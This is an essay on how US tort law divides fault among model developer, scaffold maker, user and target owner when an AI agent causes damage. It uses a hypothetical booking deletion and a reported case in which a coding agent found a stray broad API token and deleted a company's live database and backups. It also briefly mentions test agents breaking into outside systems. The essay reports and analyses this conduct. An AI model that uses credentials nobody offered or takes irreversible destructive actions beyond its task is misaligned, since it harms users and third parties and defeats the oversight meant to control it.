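# Dividing fault when an AI agent does harm: the model, the scaffold, the user and the insecure target

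## Who is involved when an agent does harm, and how courts divide fault

An AI agent is an AI model connected to tools, so that it acts in several steps towards a goal instead of only answering in text. Businesses use agents to write software, manage bookings, move files and pay invoices. When an agent damages something, whoever bears the loss will usually look for someone to pay for it. Such claims fall under tort law, the rules under which people and companies compensate others for harm they have wrongfully caused. In the United States, most tort law is state law, made partly by judges and partly by legislatures, and it differs a good deal between states.

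An agent's accident tends to involve several careless parties. One company trained the model, another built the software around it, a customer gave the instruction, and the owner of the damaged system may have left it easy to damage. Courts developed rules for this pattern long before AI, in cases such as three-car collisions and injuries from badly guarded machines. Some rules cover what happens when the victim was also careless, and others decide who bears the loss when one of the wrongdoers has no money. On the same facts, a victim with a loss of $1,000,000 may collect nothing under one state's rules and $850,000 under another's.

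### One task and the parties behind it

Suppose an events company rents halls from a conference venue, and its manager tells an agent to cancel the company's duplicate bookings for next spring. The manager types this into the scaffold (some engineers say harness), the software around the model that gives it tools, permissions, memory and instructions. The scaffold adds its own standing instructions and a list of available tools to the manager's sentence, then sends all the text to the model. The model only takes in and puts out text, so it cannot change a booking by itself. It returns a request to use a tool, in this case to search the venue's booking system for the company's name. The scaffold runs the search with a login that the venue issued to the events company and sends the results to the model, which produces the next request. This repeats until the model outputs a message that the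 task is finished.

Now suppose the login gives access to every customer's bookings. The model mistakes several thousand of other customers' bookings for duplicates and requests their deletion, and the scaffold carries out the request without human approval. The venue has no recent backup, so it spends weeks rebuilding its calendar, loses events to competitors, and ends up $1,000,000 worse off.

Nobody in this story decided to delete other people's bookings. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) separates goal autonomy, which only the human user has, from solution autonomy, which the user hands to the agent. The manager chose the goal, but the means emerged step by step as the agent ran, and each party could have taken precautions that the others could not.

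| Party | Who it is | Precautions that only it can take |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Model developer | The company that trained the model | Change the training; test the model for destructive mistakes before release; tell buyers which mistakes recur |
| Scaffold maker | The company that built the software around the model | Make bulk deletions wait for a person's approval; restrict the tools; build in an undo |
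| Deployer | The business that puts the agent to use or offers it to others | Decide which customers and tasks to accept; choose the default settings; watch for trouble across customers |
| User | The person or firm whose instruction set the agent to work | Word the instruction; choose which logins to hand over; check the agent's plan |
| Target owner | The owner of the system that the agent damaged or entered | Issue narrow logins; keep backups; block abnormal bulk changes |

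In the example, the scaffold maker is also the deployer because it sells the agent to the events company, so four parties fill the five roles. A firm that builds an agent for its own staff would be scaffold maker, deployer and user at once. The labels also vary between texts. In the European Union's AI Act, "provider" means the developer, and "deployer" means the party that Reed and colleagues call the user.

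The party that best understands a risk is often not the one that can control it. Reed and colleagues write that developers know how their models fail but not how customers will use them. Deployers adapt the model to the setting where the harm occurs, and are often smaller and less technically capable than the developer. Users know their own purposes best but may know none of the limitations that developers and deployers have found. Some risks also arise only from the combination. The venue's loose login did little damage while people used it one booking at a time, and a model prone to deleting too much would have been tolerable inside a scaffold that asked for confirmation first. Writing about regulation, Reed and colleagues conclude that no single party should carry the whole burden. Tort law similarly divides responsibility by assigning each party a percentage of the fault.

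The agent itself gets no percentage of the fault. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) explain in *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* that an AI system is not a legal person under current tort doctrine, so it cannot be a defendant, bear fault or compensate anyone, and a court has to trace responsibility to a person or a company. Nobody would pay a share assigned to the agent. If a jury could put 20% on the agent, and each defendant owed only its own percentage, the venue would bear $200,000 of the loss. Treating the agent as a machine that its user chose does not settle who is responsible either. Reed and colleagues point out that responsibility for a machine depends on which failures its owner could foresee and what precautions the owner took.

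### What the venue has to prove

The usual claim is negligence, which means causing harm by failing to take the care a reasonable person would have taken. Nguyen and colleagues list its elements as a duty, a breach of that duty, factual causation, a legally sufficient connection to the injury, and damages. The venue has to prove all five against each defendant.

Duty may be the hardest element to prove against the scaffold maker. The two companies never dealt with each other, and a doctrine called the economic loss rule often blocks negligence claims for purely financial loss. The example assumes that the claim gets past this rule. Breach is easier to prove, because a reasonable scaffold maker would have required approval before the agent deleted several thousand records. For factual causation, courts ask whether the loss would have happened but for the lapse. If approval had been required,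 the manager would have seen a long list of strangers' names and stopped the deletion.

Whether the connection is legally sufficient depends largely on foreseeability, which is harder to establish with AI. Reed and colleagues cite the legal scholar Andrew Selbst, who argues that many AI errors, perhaps most, are unforeseeable unless the system can be made transparent. How much this helps a defendant depends on how specifically the court describes the risk. Nobody could have predicted that the model would misread these particular bookings, but a careful designer guards against the risk that an agent with deletion rights will sometimes delete the wrong thing. The broader description seems to fit a scaffold maker better, because it decides what the agent may delete. A model developer several contracts away can more easily argue for the narrower one.

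When several parties were careless, every lapse passes the but-for test. A narrow login, an approval step, a more cautious model or a manager who looked would each have prevented the loss. Each party therefore caused the whole harm, which lawyers call an indivisible injury. Brewer (1985), in *Where Is the Principle of Fairness in Joint and Several Liability*, says the test for divisibility is whether anyone can practicably apportion the harm, and courts use a reasonable method where one exists. In 1920, a Missouri court made a dog owner pay in proportion to how many of the dogs that did the damage were his. If an unrelated disk failure had destroyed the venue's photo archive in the same week, that loss could also be separated from the rest. The $1,000,000 loss from the deleted bookings cannot be divided in this way.

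### Where the percentages come from

Causation cannot divide an indivisible loss, so the law divides it by fault. A judge or jury assigns each party a share of fault, as a percentage of the total. The leading guide is the volume on apportionment of liability in the American Law Institute's *Restatement of the Law Third, Torts* (2000). The Institute is a private body of judges, lawyers and scholars. Its restatements are not statutes, but courts often follow them.

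Section 8 of that volume, quoted in Edelman (2007), *What Are We Comparing in Comparative Negligence?*, lists two factors. The first is the nature of the person's risk-creating conduct, including any awareness of the risk, indifference to it, or intent to harm. The second is "the strength of the causal connection" between that conduct and the harm. Under a comment on the section, the factfinder should consider how attenuated the connection is, when each person acted, and how the risks created compare with the harm that followed.

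A jury applying these factors to the venue's case might assign 35% of the fault to the manager, who had read advice to check cancellations before they went through, ignored it, and let the agent run unattended on someone else's system. The scaffold maker might bear 30% because it knew that customers ignore such advice and could have built the check into the software. The model developer might bear 20% because it had seen the over-deletion in its own tests and told nobody, though it was further removed from the event. The venue might bear the remaining 15% for its loose login and missing backup, which dated from long before. These figures are illustrative and no court has found them; another jury could fairly move any of them by ten points.

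Juries write these percentages on a form. On a Colorado form that Edelman reproduces, the jury first answers whether each side was negligent and whether that negligence was a proximate cause of the loss. It then divides the combined negligence between the sides by percentage. Last, it sets the damages without regard to the victim's own fault, and the judge applies the percentages to that amount.

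Edelman complains that nobody tells the jury what unit to measure fault in. In his example, a landlord skimps on asbestos removal and a tenant smokes, and the jury would have to decide how many packs a day equal a botched removal. The same problem arises with agents. Suppose the scaffold maker should have spent $100,000 on safeguards and spent $20,000, while the venue should have spent $5,000 on backups and spent $3,000. In dollars, the scaffold maker accounts for about 98% of the total shortfall. But as a percentage of what each should have spent, the scaffold maker fell 80% short and the venue 40% short, a two-to-one split.

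Edelman recommends the dollar-style comparison when one party's care can directly replace the other's, and the proportional comparison when each party's care strengthens or weakens the effect of the other's. An approval step and a backup seem closer to the second case, since each reduces whatever risk the other leaves. But no standard jury instruction includes this rule, and a conscientious jury could reach either answer.

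Courts can divide fault in the same way under strict product liability, which is liability for a defective product without proof of carelessness. The California Supreme Court held this in *Daly v. General Motors* (1978).

### When the victim was careless too

Under the older American rule, contributory negligence, a victim who was at fault at all cannot recover damages. The venue, at 15% fault, gets nothing. Bloomberg Law's *Contributory Negligence and Apportionment of Fault* lists Alabama, Maryland, North Carolina, Virginia and Washington, D.C. as the places that still apply the rule.

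The rule has exceptions. It is typically no defence to gross negligence or wanton conduct. Under the doctrine of last clear chance, a careless victim can also recover from a defendant who afterwards had ample time and opportunity to avoid the accident. A target owner who had left a login insecure for years could invoke that doctrine against a manager who watched the deletions happen and could have stopped them that afternoon.

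A collision in Los Angeles one evening in November 1968 led to the case that best shows why most states gave up the rule. Nga Li turned left across three lanes of traffic towards a service station. A taxi came over the crest of a hill at about 30 miles an hour, went through a yellow light and struck the back of her car. The trial judge found that the taxi had been going too fast for that stretch of road and that Li had turned when it was dangerously close. Because Li was also negligent, she recovered no damages.

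In 1975 the California Supreme Court abandoned the rule in *Li v. Yellow Cab Co.* It reasoned that where liability rests on fault, "the extent of fault should govern the extent of liability". It added that juries were already evading the rule, haphazardly, by awarding careless victims a reduced sum. The court instead adopted comparative negligence, which reduces a careless victim's recovery by the victim's own share of fault. The venue's 15% share therefore reduces its recovery by $150,000, to $850,000.

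The court also had to choose between two versions of comparative negligence. The pure version reduces the victim's damages by their share of the fault, however large, so a victim who is 75% at fault still recovers a quarter of the loss. The modified version does the same up to a threshold, beyond which the victim gets nothing. The main argument for a threshold is the moral one that a person more at fault should not collect from a person less at fault. The California court chose the pure version. It reasoned that a threshold would only move the arbitrary cutoff, since a plaintiff 49% at fault would recover 51% of the damages and a plaintiff 50% at fault would recover nothing. Wisconsin, which used a threshold, had seen many appeals over whether the two sides' negligence was exactly equal.

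The venue's 15% share is well below any threshold, but a target owner's share might not always be. If a jury judged the missing backup more harshly and assigned the venue 49% of the fault, the venue would recover $510,000 under either version of the rule. At exactly 50%, it would recover $500,000 in Connecticut or Delaware, which bar only a plaintiff whose fault exceeds the defendant's, and nothing in Arkansas or Colorado, where equal fault also bars recovery. At 51%, it would recover nothing in any of the four states. The Louisiana Legislature has adopted a bar at 51%, effective January 1, 2026, and its act requires the judge to tell the jury what effect the percentages have.

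### When one defendant cannot pay

Under comparative negligence, the venue recovers $850,000 if everyone pays. The remaining rules affect the venue only when someone cannot pay. Suppose the events company has no assets and no insurance.

Under several liability (also called proportionate liability), each defendant owes only its own share. The developer pays $200,000 and the scaffold maker pays $300,000, but the events company does not pay its $350,000. The venue therefore collects $500,000 and bears the other half of the loss, although the jury assigned it only 15% of the fault.

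Under joint and several liability, the venue may instead collect the whole recoverable loss from any one liable defendant, and would probably choose the richest, say the model developer. After paying the $850,000, the developer would have a right of contribution, which is a claim against the other wrongdoers for what it paid beyond its share. If all were solvent, it would recover $300,000 from the scaffold maker and $350,000 from the user, and bear only its own $200,000 share.

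If the user is insolvent, the venue still receives its $850,000, and the other defendants must cover the user's share. California divides an insolvent party's share equitably among the solvent ones, as the state's Supreme Court explained in *DaFonte v. Up-Right, Inc.* (1992). Fault is split 20 to 30 between the developer and the scaffold maker, so the developer covers $140,000 of the missing $350,000 and the scaffold maker covers $210,000. In total, the developer pays $340,000 and the scaffold maker $510,000. An earlier uniform act, from 1955, divided contribution equally rather than by fault, and under it each would have paid $425,000.

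A developer that is 20% at fault but pays 34% of the loss will feel unfairly treated, but it could have to pay a much larger share. In an example from Nguyen and colleagues, a defendant who is 1% at fault pays $99,000 of a $100,000 loss because the defendant who is 98% at fault has little money. The California Supreme Court gave three reasons for keeping joint and several liability in a 1978 motorcycle case: the injury is indivisible, the plaintiff's conduct is less blameworthy than the defendants', and injured people should receive full compensation. Brewer sets out these reasons and disputes them. The second reason fits target owners less well than it fits most accident victims. A plaintiff's carelessness is supposed to be less blameworthy because it mainly endangers the plaintiff, but a badly secured system often holds other people's records. In the venue example, customers lost their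 bookings.

Brewer objects that both rules assign uncollectible shares according to which side of the case a party is on, rather than according to fault. He prefers the rule in the Uniform Comparative Fault Act, which a national conference of state-law drafters adopted in 1977 as a model for legislatures. The Michigan Supreme Court quotes the Act's main sections in *Department of Transportation v. Thrasher* (1994). The Act starts from joint and several liability, but if a party asks within a year of the judgment, the court must determine which shares are uncollectible and reallocate them among all the other parties according to fault, "including a claimant at fault".

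In the venue's case, the remaining parties hold 65 points of fault: 20 for the developer, 30 for the scaffold maker and 15 for the venue. The venue therefore absorbs 15/65 of the missing $350,000, about $81,000, and recovers about $769,000. The developer pays about $308,000 and the scaffold maker about $462,000. On these facts, this seems the fairest of the results, because the venue loses some extra money for its carelessness but does not bear the whole shortfall from another party's bankruptcy.

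### Absent parties and early settlements

The venue might never sue the events company, perhaps because the company is a good customer. Depending on the state, a jury may still assign the company a share of the fault, called nonparty fault because the company is not a defendant in the case. Bloomberg Law reports that some states require this, some forbid it, and others allow it only under certain conditions.

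Where several liability applies and the jury counts nonparties, leaving the user out costs the venue $350,000, just as insolvency did. The Uniform Act instead ignores people whom nobody has joined, so the percentages must add up to 100 among those present. If the jury keeps the same proportions, the venue's 15 points out of 65 become about 23%, and it recovers about $769,000, the same sum as under reallocation. The drafters' commentary says the limit is meant to push both sides to bring everyone into one case. A local events company is easier to bring in than a model developer in another country.

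Rules also differ on how one party's settlement affects what the others owe. Suppose the user settles early for $100,000. The Uniform Act reduces the venue's claim by the user's full share, $350,000, so the venue can still collect $500,000 from the developer and the scaffold maker and ends with $600,000. The Michigan release statute that the Michigan Supreme Court compared with the Act subtracted only the money paid in the settlement. Under that statute, the venue could pursue the other two for $750,000 and end with the full $850,000, while they covered the remaining $250,000 of the user's share. The Act's drafters accepted that their version might discourage victims from settling.

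### What changes from state to state

The American Law Institute's restatement sets out five alternative tracks for cases with several wrongdoers, without choosing among them: joint and several liability, several liability, joint and several liability with reallocation, a hybrid that depends on a defendant's percentage, and a hybrid that depends on the type of damages. For the venue, if the user is insolvent, no one else is absent, and the loss is wholly economic, the tracks differ as follows:

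| Rule | Where it applies | The venue recovers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Contributory negligence | Alabama | $0 |
| Several liability | Arizona, in most cases | $500,000 |
| Several liability below a fault threshold | Texas | $500,000 |
| Joint and several liability with reallocation | The Uniform Comparative Fault Act | about $769,000 |
| Joint and several liability for economic loss only | California | $850,000 |

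According to the American Medical Association's *State Laws Chart I* (2026), Alabama keeps full joint and several liability, so a venue that was not at fault could recover its entire $1,000,000 from a developer that was 1% at fault. If the venue was itself 1% at fault, it would lose an ordinary negligence claim altogether. A defendant there therefore has a strong reason to look for even a small fault by the venue, such as an old password or a skipped backup.

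Arizona abolished joint and several liability in most cases from January 1988, because solvent defendants had been paying for insolvent ones even when their own fault was small. Myers argues in *Tort "Reform" in Arizona* that the change was about as unjust as the old rule, since the plaintiff now bears the risk that a defendant can't pay. According to *Joint and Several Liability*, a list kept by the American Tort Reform Association, which campaigns for such limits, Texas makes a defendant pay only its own percentage unless that percentage is around half or more, and lets defendants blame outside parties without bringing them into the case. In the example, nobody reaches half, and even if somebody did, the threshold would help the venue only if that party had money.

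Few states have adopted reallocation. Brewer found in 1985 that only Minnesota had done so, and the Minnesota Legislature's *2007 Minnesota Statutes* still contained the Uniform Act's wording almost unchanged.

California's rule matters most for agents because many AI companies operate there. In 1986 its voters passed Proposition 51, a measure against what its text called the "deep pocket" rule. It added section 1431.2 to the California Civil Code, which covers claims for personal injury, property damage and wrongful death. Under that section, liability is several for non-economic damages, such as pain, emotional distress and injury to reputation. Liability remains joint and several for economic damages, which the section defines as objectively verifiable monetary losses.

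*DaFonte* illustrates the split. A grape harvester's conveyor belt caught the arm of a fifteen-year-old farm worker on his second day in the job. The jury put 15% of the fault on him, 45% on his employer and 40% on the harvester's manufacturer, and set economic damages at $355,000 and non-economic damages at $300,000. Workers' compensation law shielded the employer from a tort suit. The trial court subtracted the boy's 15% of all damages and the employer's 45% of the non-economic damages, and ordered the manufacturer to pay $421,750. The manufacturer's own 40% share was $262,000, and the remaining $159,750 was the employer's 45% of the economic damages. The California Supreme Court upheld this treatment of the non-economic damages and sent the case back for a recalculation of the credit for benefits already paid.

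Most losses from agents so far have been economic: lost data, downtime, repair work and lost business. The statute expressly counts loss of use of property, repair or replacement costs, and loss of business opportunities as economic damages. So the reform that voters passed to protect wealthy defendants does little for a model developer in the typical agent case. The developer is still liable for the whole $850,000 if the venue chooses to collect from it.

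The result changes slightly when the victim is a person. If the venue belonged to a sole owner, and $200,000 of the $1,000,000 was for distress and a damaged reputation, the owner would recover $680,000 of the economic loss from any solvent defendant. For the non-economic loss, the owner would collect only the developer's $40,000 share and the scaffold maker's $60,000 share. The owner would receive $780,000 in total and go without the insolvent user's $70,000 share of the non-economic loss.

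## The PocketOS deletion: a model, a coding tool, a customer and a cloud host

A real case closely resembles the venue example. On April 24, 2026, an AI agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company whose software handles reservations, payments and vehicle tracking for car-rental businesses. The agent was Cursor, a coding tool, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. PocketOS kept its database with Railway, a cloud host.

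Anthropic was the model developer, and Cursor was both scaffold maker and deployer. PocketOS was the user, and it shared the role of target owner with Railway because it owned the data and Railway ran the system that held it. Any fault on PocketOS's part would reduce the damages it could recover and could also make it liable to its customers.

### Nine seconds and a weekend

Most of what the public knows comes from *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, which PocketOS founder Jer Crane posted on X on Saturday, April 25. The agent was doing a routine job in the staging environment, a copy of the system used for testing, when it found a login that did not match. It looked for a way to delete a volume (a storage disk at Railway) instead of stopping to report the problem.

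The agent found an API token in a file unrelated to the job. An API token is a string of characters that a program uses instead of a password. Crane had created this one to add and remove web domains, but it also allowed every other operation, including deletion. The agent sent Railway a single command with the token and the volume's identifier. In nine seconds, the command deleted the volume, which held the live data, and the backups that Railway stored with it.

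Crane alerted Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, within ten minutes. Cooper replied that this "1000% shouldn't be possible", but more than thirty hours later Railway still could not tell Crane whether it could recover anything. On Saturday morning, drivers arrived to collect cars from rental companies that had no record of who they were. PocketOS restored a three-month-old backup, and Crane spent the day helping the companies rebuild their bookings from payment records, calendars and confirmation emails.

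Railway restored the data on Sunday. Crane and Cooper both confirmed that it did so within thirty minutes after they made contact, according to Leib's ABC News report, *'Rogue' AI agent went haywire at tech company* (2026). The recovery was apparently complete, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026).

Crane's post of April 25 places the deletion "yesterday afternoon", and AI Incident Database's *Cursor* page also gives April 24. Some reports date it to April 25, including Cyber Security News' *AI Coding Agent Powered by Claude Opus 4.6 Deletes Production Database* (2026), which gives "Friday, April 25", although that day was a Saturday.

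Cooper told ABC News that a "rogue customer AI" with a fully permissioned token had called an old part of Railway's system that lacked the company's usual delay on deletions. Railway then added the delay there. Tom's Hardware had seen no statement from Cursor or Anthropic.

Crane also asked the agent why it had deleted the volume. Its answer, which many reports called a confession, listed the safety rules it had broken and stated that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the test environment. A court should give this answer little weight as evidence of the cause; session logs are better evidence. ServiceNow's *Learnings from when an AI agent goes rogue*, for which Crane later showed his files on camera, warns that a model can produce a fluent explanation with no causal link to what happened.

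The answer is more useful for the rule it quoted, which barred destructive git commands unless the user asked for them. Git is a program that tracks versions of code, so deleting a disk at a cloud host is not a git command. Whoever wrote the rule clearly wanted to prevent actions like this deletion, but the wording may not have covered it.

### What each company could have done differently

| Party | The lapse a claimant would allege | Precaution that would probably have prevented the loss | Best defence |
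| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | Its model used a login that nobody had offered it and deleted data that nobody had asked it to delete | Train the model to stop and ask when a login fails | Other companies controlled what the agent could reach |
| Cursor | Its tool ran an irreversible command without a person's approval | Hold deletion commands for approval, using a check outside the model | The customer chooses the approval settings and accepts the risk |
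| PocketOS | It left a powerful token where the agent could find it, and had no recent backup elsewhere | Lock the token away; keep a daily copy with another company | Railway gave no warning of what the token could do |
| Railway | It let one command delete the data and its backups at once | Apply the 48-hour delay that its dashboard already had | It carried out a valid command, as its documentation said it would |

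The evidence is strongest against Railway. A customer who deleted a volume in Railway's dashboard had 48 hours to undo it, while the same deletion through the API, the interface that programs use, took effect at once. Railway employee Mahmoud Abdelwahab acknowledges this difference in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. An engineering post by Abdelwahab describes a single function that deletes a volume either immediately or after a delay, depending on a setting, so extending the delay to the API probably took little work.

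On April 13, eleven days before the PocketOS deletion, another Railway customer deleted the wrong volume with the same command and asked for help in a forum thread, *Postgress volume lost* (antjanlaban, 2026). A Railway employee answered that the API "bypasses this safeguard and deletes immediately". The thread does not show the exact date of the answer, so it may not prove that Railway's staff had discussed the danger before April 24. But the employee also quoted Railway's documentation, which warned that the command permanently deletes the volume and all its data. That warning also helps Railway's case, because PocketOS could have read it.

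The two companies disagree about whether customers could restrict a Railway token's access. Crane wrote that they could not limit it to particular operations or environments. Abdelwahab said narrower tokens existed, including some for a single project, but the screens did not make the choice obvious and the easiest path produced a token with too much access. So even by Railway's account, its design steered customers towards the dangerous option.

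In *The AI Didn't Go Rogue. Guardrails Were Never There* (2026), Jason Priebe, a lawyer at Seyfarth Shaw, counts four failures: the unrestricted token, the missing confirmation step, the backups stored beside the data, and the lack of human approval. The first three concern Railway's design. Priebe treats Railway's later repair as telling, but American courts generally do not let a plaintiff use a later repair to prove earlier carelessness. PocketOS could instead rely on the dashboard's delay, because it existed before the accident.

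Railway was also slow to recover the data. Abdelwahab writes that the company keeps off-site "disaster backups" for every customer, and that the deletion had only made PocketOS's backups look unavailable. Most of the weekend's trouble therefore came from the thirty-odd hours before anyone restored the data. A judge could assign Railway a larger share of the loss from this delay. The other parties would still bear some of it, because slow recovery is a foreseeable result of an accident.

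In his criticism of Cursor, Crane quotes its documentation, which said that its "Destructive Guardrails" could stop commands that might destroy a live system. He also cites a Cursor employee's acknowledgment in December 2025 of a critical bug in a mode meant to hold the agent back until the user approved its plan. *Claude Code Assassin ==> Cursor Support Hides*, a user complaint from July 2025, alleges that Claude wiped a polling system during work in Cursor. No court has tested these complaints, but they would make it hard for Cursor to argue that it could not foresee a destructive command. Cursor's share of the fault would depend heavily on whether PocketOS had switched on automatic execution, which the published accounts leave unclear.

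ServiceNow reports that PocketOS kept the token in an ordinary file instead of a secrets manager, a program that stores logins securely. Crane says he would never have stored it had he known what it could do. This is a good defense against a charge of recklessness but a weaker one against carelessness, because a careful firm keeps any live login away from an agent working on tests.

PocketOS also relied on backups that, according to Railway's documentation, would be deleted along with the volume. The *Backups* page lists daily, weekly and monthly schedules, but a customer who used all three would still have had every copy in one place. With a nightly copy stored at another company, PocketOS could have been running again that evening.

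The case against Anthropic is the least developed. Crane left the model's responsibility for a later post. A model that uses a stray login to delete something nobody asked it to delete has failed in the ordinary sense. ServiceNow argues that the model did not fail and that everything around it did, but ServiceNow sells software for controlling agents and has an interest in that conclusion. It is harder to tell whether Anthropic was negligent. The case for negligence would be much stronger if Anthropic's own tests had shown the model using logins this way and the company had not warned buyers.

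### Two reasonable ways to divide the fault

No court has divided the fault for this deletion, and nobody has published a figure for PocketOS's loss, so the percentages and the $100,000 loss below are illustrations. The percentages are based on the Restatement's two factors, conduct and causal connection.

| | A judge who stresses awareness | A judge who stresses control |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Railway | 45% | 25% |
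| PocketOS | 25% | 55% |
| Cursor | 20% | 15% |
| Anthropic | 10% | 5% |
| PocketOS recovers under pure comparative negligence | $75,000 | $45,000 |
| PocketOS recovers where fault above 50% bars the claim | $75,000 | $0 |
| PocketOS recovers under contributory negligence | $0 | $0 |

A judge who stresses awareness would start with what each company knew. Railway knew that its API skipped the delay, and the day before the accident it was promoting a new way for AI agents to connect. Cursor knew that agents sometimes ignored instructions. PocketOS did not know that a token for web domains could delete its business data.

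A judge who stresses control would focus on PocketOS, which chose the agent, gave it access to the files, left the token among them and had no recent copy of the data elsewhere. PocketOS could have fixed most of this in an afternoon without anyone's help. On this view, Railway ran a storage service that carried out a valid command from its customer's account.

The first reading seems somewhat better, because Railway had already built the missing safeguard and could have protected all its customers at once. But the second reading is not unreasonable, and in a state with a fault threshold it would bar PocketOS's entire claim.

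### What PocketOS could collect

Anthropic and Cursor, at least, could afford to pay, so the obstacles for PocketOS are legal. SpaceX completed its purchase of Cursor for $60 billion in August 2026, according to iClarified's *SpaceX Completes Acquisition of AI Code Editor Cursor* (2026). *SpaceX Renames Cursor to Grok Build and Revamps Its AI Coding Tools* (Levytam, 2026) reports that the tool has since become Grok Build. A company normally keeps its old debts when it changes owners.

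The largest is the economic loss rule, which blocks most negligence claims for financial loss unless the loss resulted from injury to a person or damage to property. The reasoning is that two companies with a contract could have agreed who would bear the risk and set the price to match, and a negligence claim would let the customer escape that bargain. PocketOS would therefore have to sue Railway and Cursor mainly for breach of contract, which means showing that the supplier broke a promise. The percentages above would matter much less, because courts generally do not reduce contract damages for the claimant's own carelessness.

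PocketOS could try to avoid the rule by arguing that erased data is damaged property. American courts have disagreed on this in insurance disputes. A federal court in Arizona held in *American Guarantee v. Ingram Micro* (2000) that computers that lost their programming in a power cut had suffered physical damage, but a federal appeals court held in *AOL v. St. Paul Mercury* (2003) that data and software are not tangible property. Even if PocketOS won this argument, Railway would answer that the data was recovered. The European Union's new product liability rules cover lost data but exclude data used for professional purposes, so they would not help PocketOS either.

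A claim that Cursor misdescribed its product might be more likely to succeed. In *Robinson Helicopter v. Dana* (2004), the California Supreme Court allowed a fraud claim for purely financial loss against a supplier that had issued false certificates for helicopter parts. Crane had quoted Cursor's advertised guardrails at length and told ABC News, "I thought we were protected." But fraud requires a knowing or reckless falsehood, and a statement that guardrails "can stop" destructive commands is not false merely because they failed once.

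A contract claim by PocketOS would be subject to the suppliers' standard terms. These usually contain disclaimers, which withdraw promises or place a risk on the customer, and caps, which limit how much the supplier pays if it is liable. Cursor's disclaimers are broad. Its June 2025 terms said that the model's suggestions may contain errors and that users bear all the risk of using them, according to Schneider (2025) in *Cursor details AI limitations and forbids some prompts*. The version effective from January 13, 2026 made users solely responsible for evaluating and acting on suggestions, according to ConductAtlas, a site that tracks such documents.

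Under Cursor's *Terms of Service*, a customer who enables automatic execution accepts "all risks associated with the execution of automatically generated code". If PocketOS enabled that feature and agreed to a version of the terms with this clause, Cursor would have a strong defence. PocketOS could reply that it accepted the risk of faulty code in its own project, but not the risk that the agent would search for a login and delete a disk at another company. That argument has some chance of succeeding, because courts tend to read unclear terms against the company that drafted them.

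Railway also disclaims warranties and caps damages. Software contracts often cap damages at the amount the customer paid over the previous twelve months. Suppose both suppliers used this formula and PocketOS paid Railway $500 a month and Cursor $200. PocketOS could then collect at most $6,000 from Railway and $2,400 from Cursor, although the judge who stressed awareness would have put $65,000 of the loss on the two suppliers.

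Liability caps are not always enforceable. California law does not let a company use a contract to excuse its own fraud or deliberate harm, and the state's courts have refused to enforce some releases for gross negligence, an extreme departure from ordinary care. PocketOS might argue that Railway was grossly negligent because it had built a delay and not applied it, but Railway's published warning makes this argument difficult.

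PocketOS used Anthropic's model through Cursor, so it may have had no contract with Anthropic, and thus no cap on Anthropic's liability. Where California's joint and several liability applied, PocketOS could in principle collect the whole $75,000 from Anthropic, even though Anthropic has the smallest share. But PocketOS would first have to get a negligence claim past the economic loss rule, and many software contracts extend their disclaimers to the seller's suppliers. If Anthropic did pay, it might struggle to recover more in contribution from Railway and Cursor than their caps would have let PocketOS collect.

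### The duty to limit the loss

Whatever legal route PocketOS took, it could not recover losses that it could reasonably have avoided after the accident. Lawyers call this the duty to mitigate, although failing to mitigate only reduces the damages and is not something anyone can sue over. The missing outside backup counts toward PocketOS's share of fault instead, because that lapse came before the deletion.

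Crane's conduct after the deletion seems to meet this standard. He contacted Railway within minutes, put the old backup into service and rebuilt bookings from other records. Much of that work proved unnecessary once the data was restored on Sunday, but a victim can generally recover the cost of reasonable efforts even when they do not help. If PocketOS had refused the restored data and gone on rebuilding by hand, it would have borne the extra cost itself.

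A supplier might also argue that some customers could have left because they read the viral post about the deletion, not because of the disruption itself. PocketOS would have to separate those losses from the rest, or show that publicity was a reasonable way to get help from a host that had given no answer for thirty hours.

### The car-rental companies

PocketOS's customers did nothing wrong. They had no say in where PocketOS kept its tokens or which agent it used. They also had no contract with Anthropic, Cursor or Railway, so no cap or disclaimer in those companies' terms binds them. If a rental company lost $5,000 on Saturday and could sue all four companies in negligence, it would recover the full sum. Under the division that stressed awareness, Railway would bear $2,250, PocketOS $1,250, Cursor $1,000 and Anthropic $500.

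The economic loss rule probably blocks this claim too, for a different reason. Financial losses spread from one business to the next, and courts fear that liability for them would have no limit. The rental companies lost bookings, their drivers may have missed flights, and a hotel may have lost a guest.

Two California Supreme Court decisions show when a business can sue for purely financial loss caused by negligence. In *J'Aire v. Gregory* (1979), a contractor hired by a county finished work on an airport restaurant late, and the restaurant's operator lost business. The operator had no contract with the contractor, but the court let it sue for negligence because the work was meant to benefit that restaurant. In *Southern California Gas Leak Cases* (2019), businesses lost customers when a gas leak drove thousands of residents from their homes. The court rejected their claims for purely financial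 loss because the gas company had not entered into any transaction meant to benefit them.

The rental companies would compare themselves to the restaurant, because PocketOS rented storage to serve them. But Railway looks more like the gas company, because it sells the same storage to anyone and probably knew nothing about the rental companies. So do Cursor and Anthropic, which are even further removed from them.

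That leaves a contract claim against PocketOS, whose own terms may also contain a cap. If a rental company won, PocketOS would want Railway or Cursor to reimburse it under an indemnity, a promise to cover another party's liability to outsiders. Railway's *Enterprise Agreement* includes reciprocal indemnities for third-party damages, alongside its caps, but a small firm on a standard plan may not have that protection. PocketOS could therefore owe its customers money that it cannot recover from its larger suppliers. If PocketOS had promised to indemnify a supplier, it could also have to cover a rental company's successful claim against that supplier.

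None of the published accounts mentions a lawsuit by PocketOS or by a rental company. Crane wrote on April 25 that PocketOS had contacted lawyers, but two days later he thanked Railway and offered to help improve its tools, as Tom's Hardware reported. With the data restored, a suit would have been over a single weekend's disruption, and legal fees could easily have exceeded any capped recovery.

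## Anthropic's test intrusions: an outside test environment and weakly secured targets

On July 30, 2026, Anthropic disclosed that agents running its Claude models had broken into the systems of three organisations during security tests. Irregular, a company that AI developers hire to measure how well their models can hack, had built the test environment. Unlike PocketOS, which had chosen the agent that deleted its data, the three organisations had no dealings with any of the companies involved.

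Anthropic was both the model developer and the user, because it trained the models and set their task. For the scaffold, Anthropic supplied its own test harness, and Irregular supplied the practice machines and their network connections. Neither company has named the targets' owners, and no contract limits what those owners can claim.

### What happened in the tests

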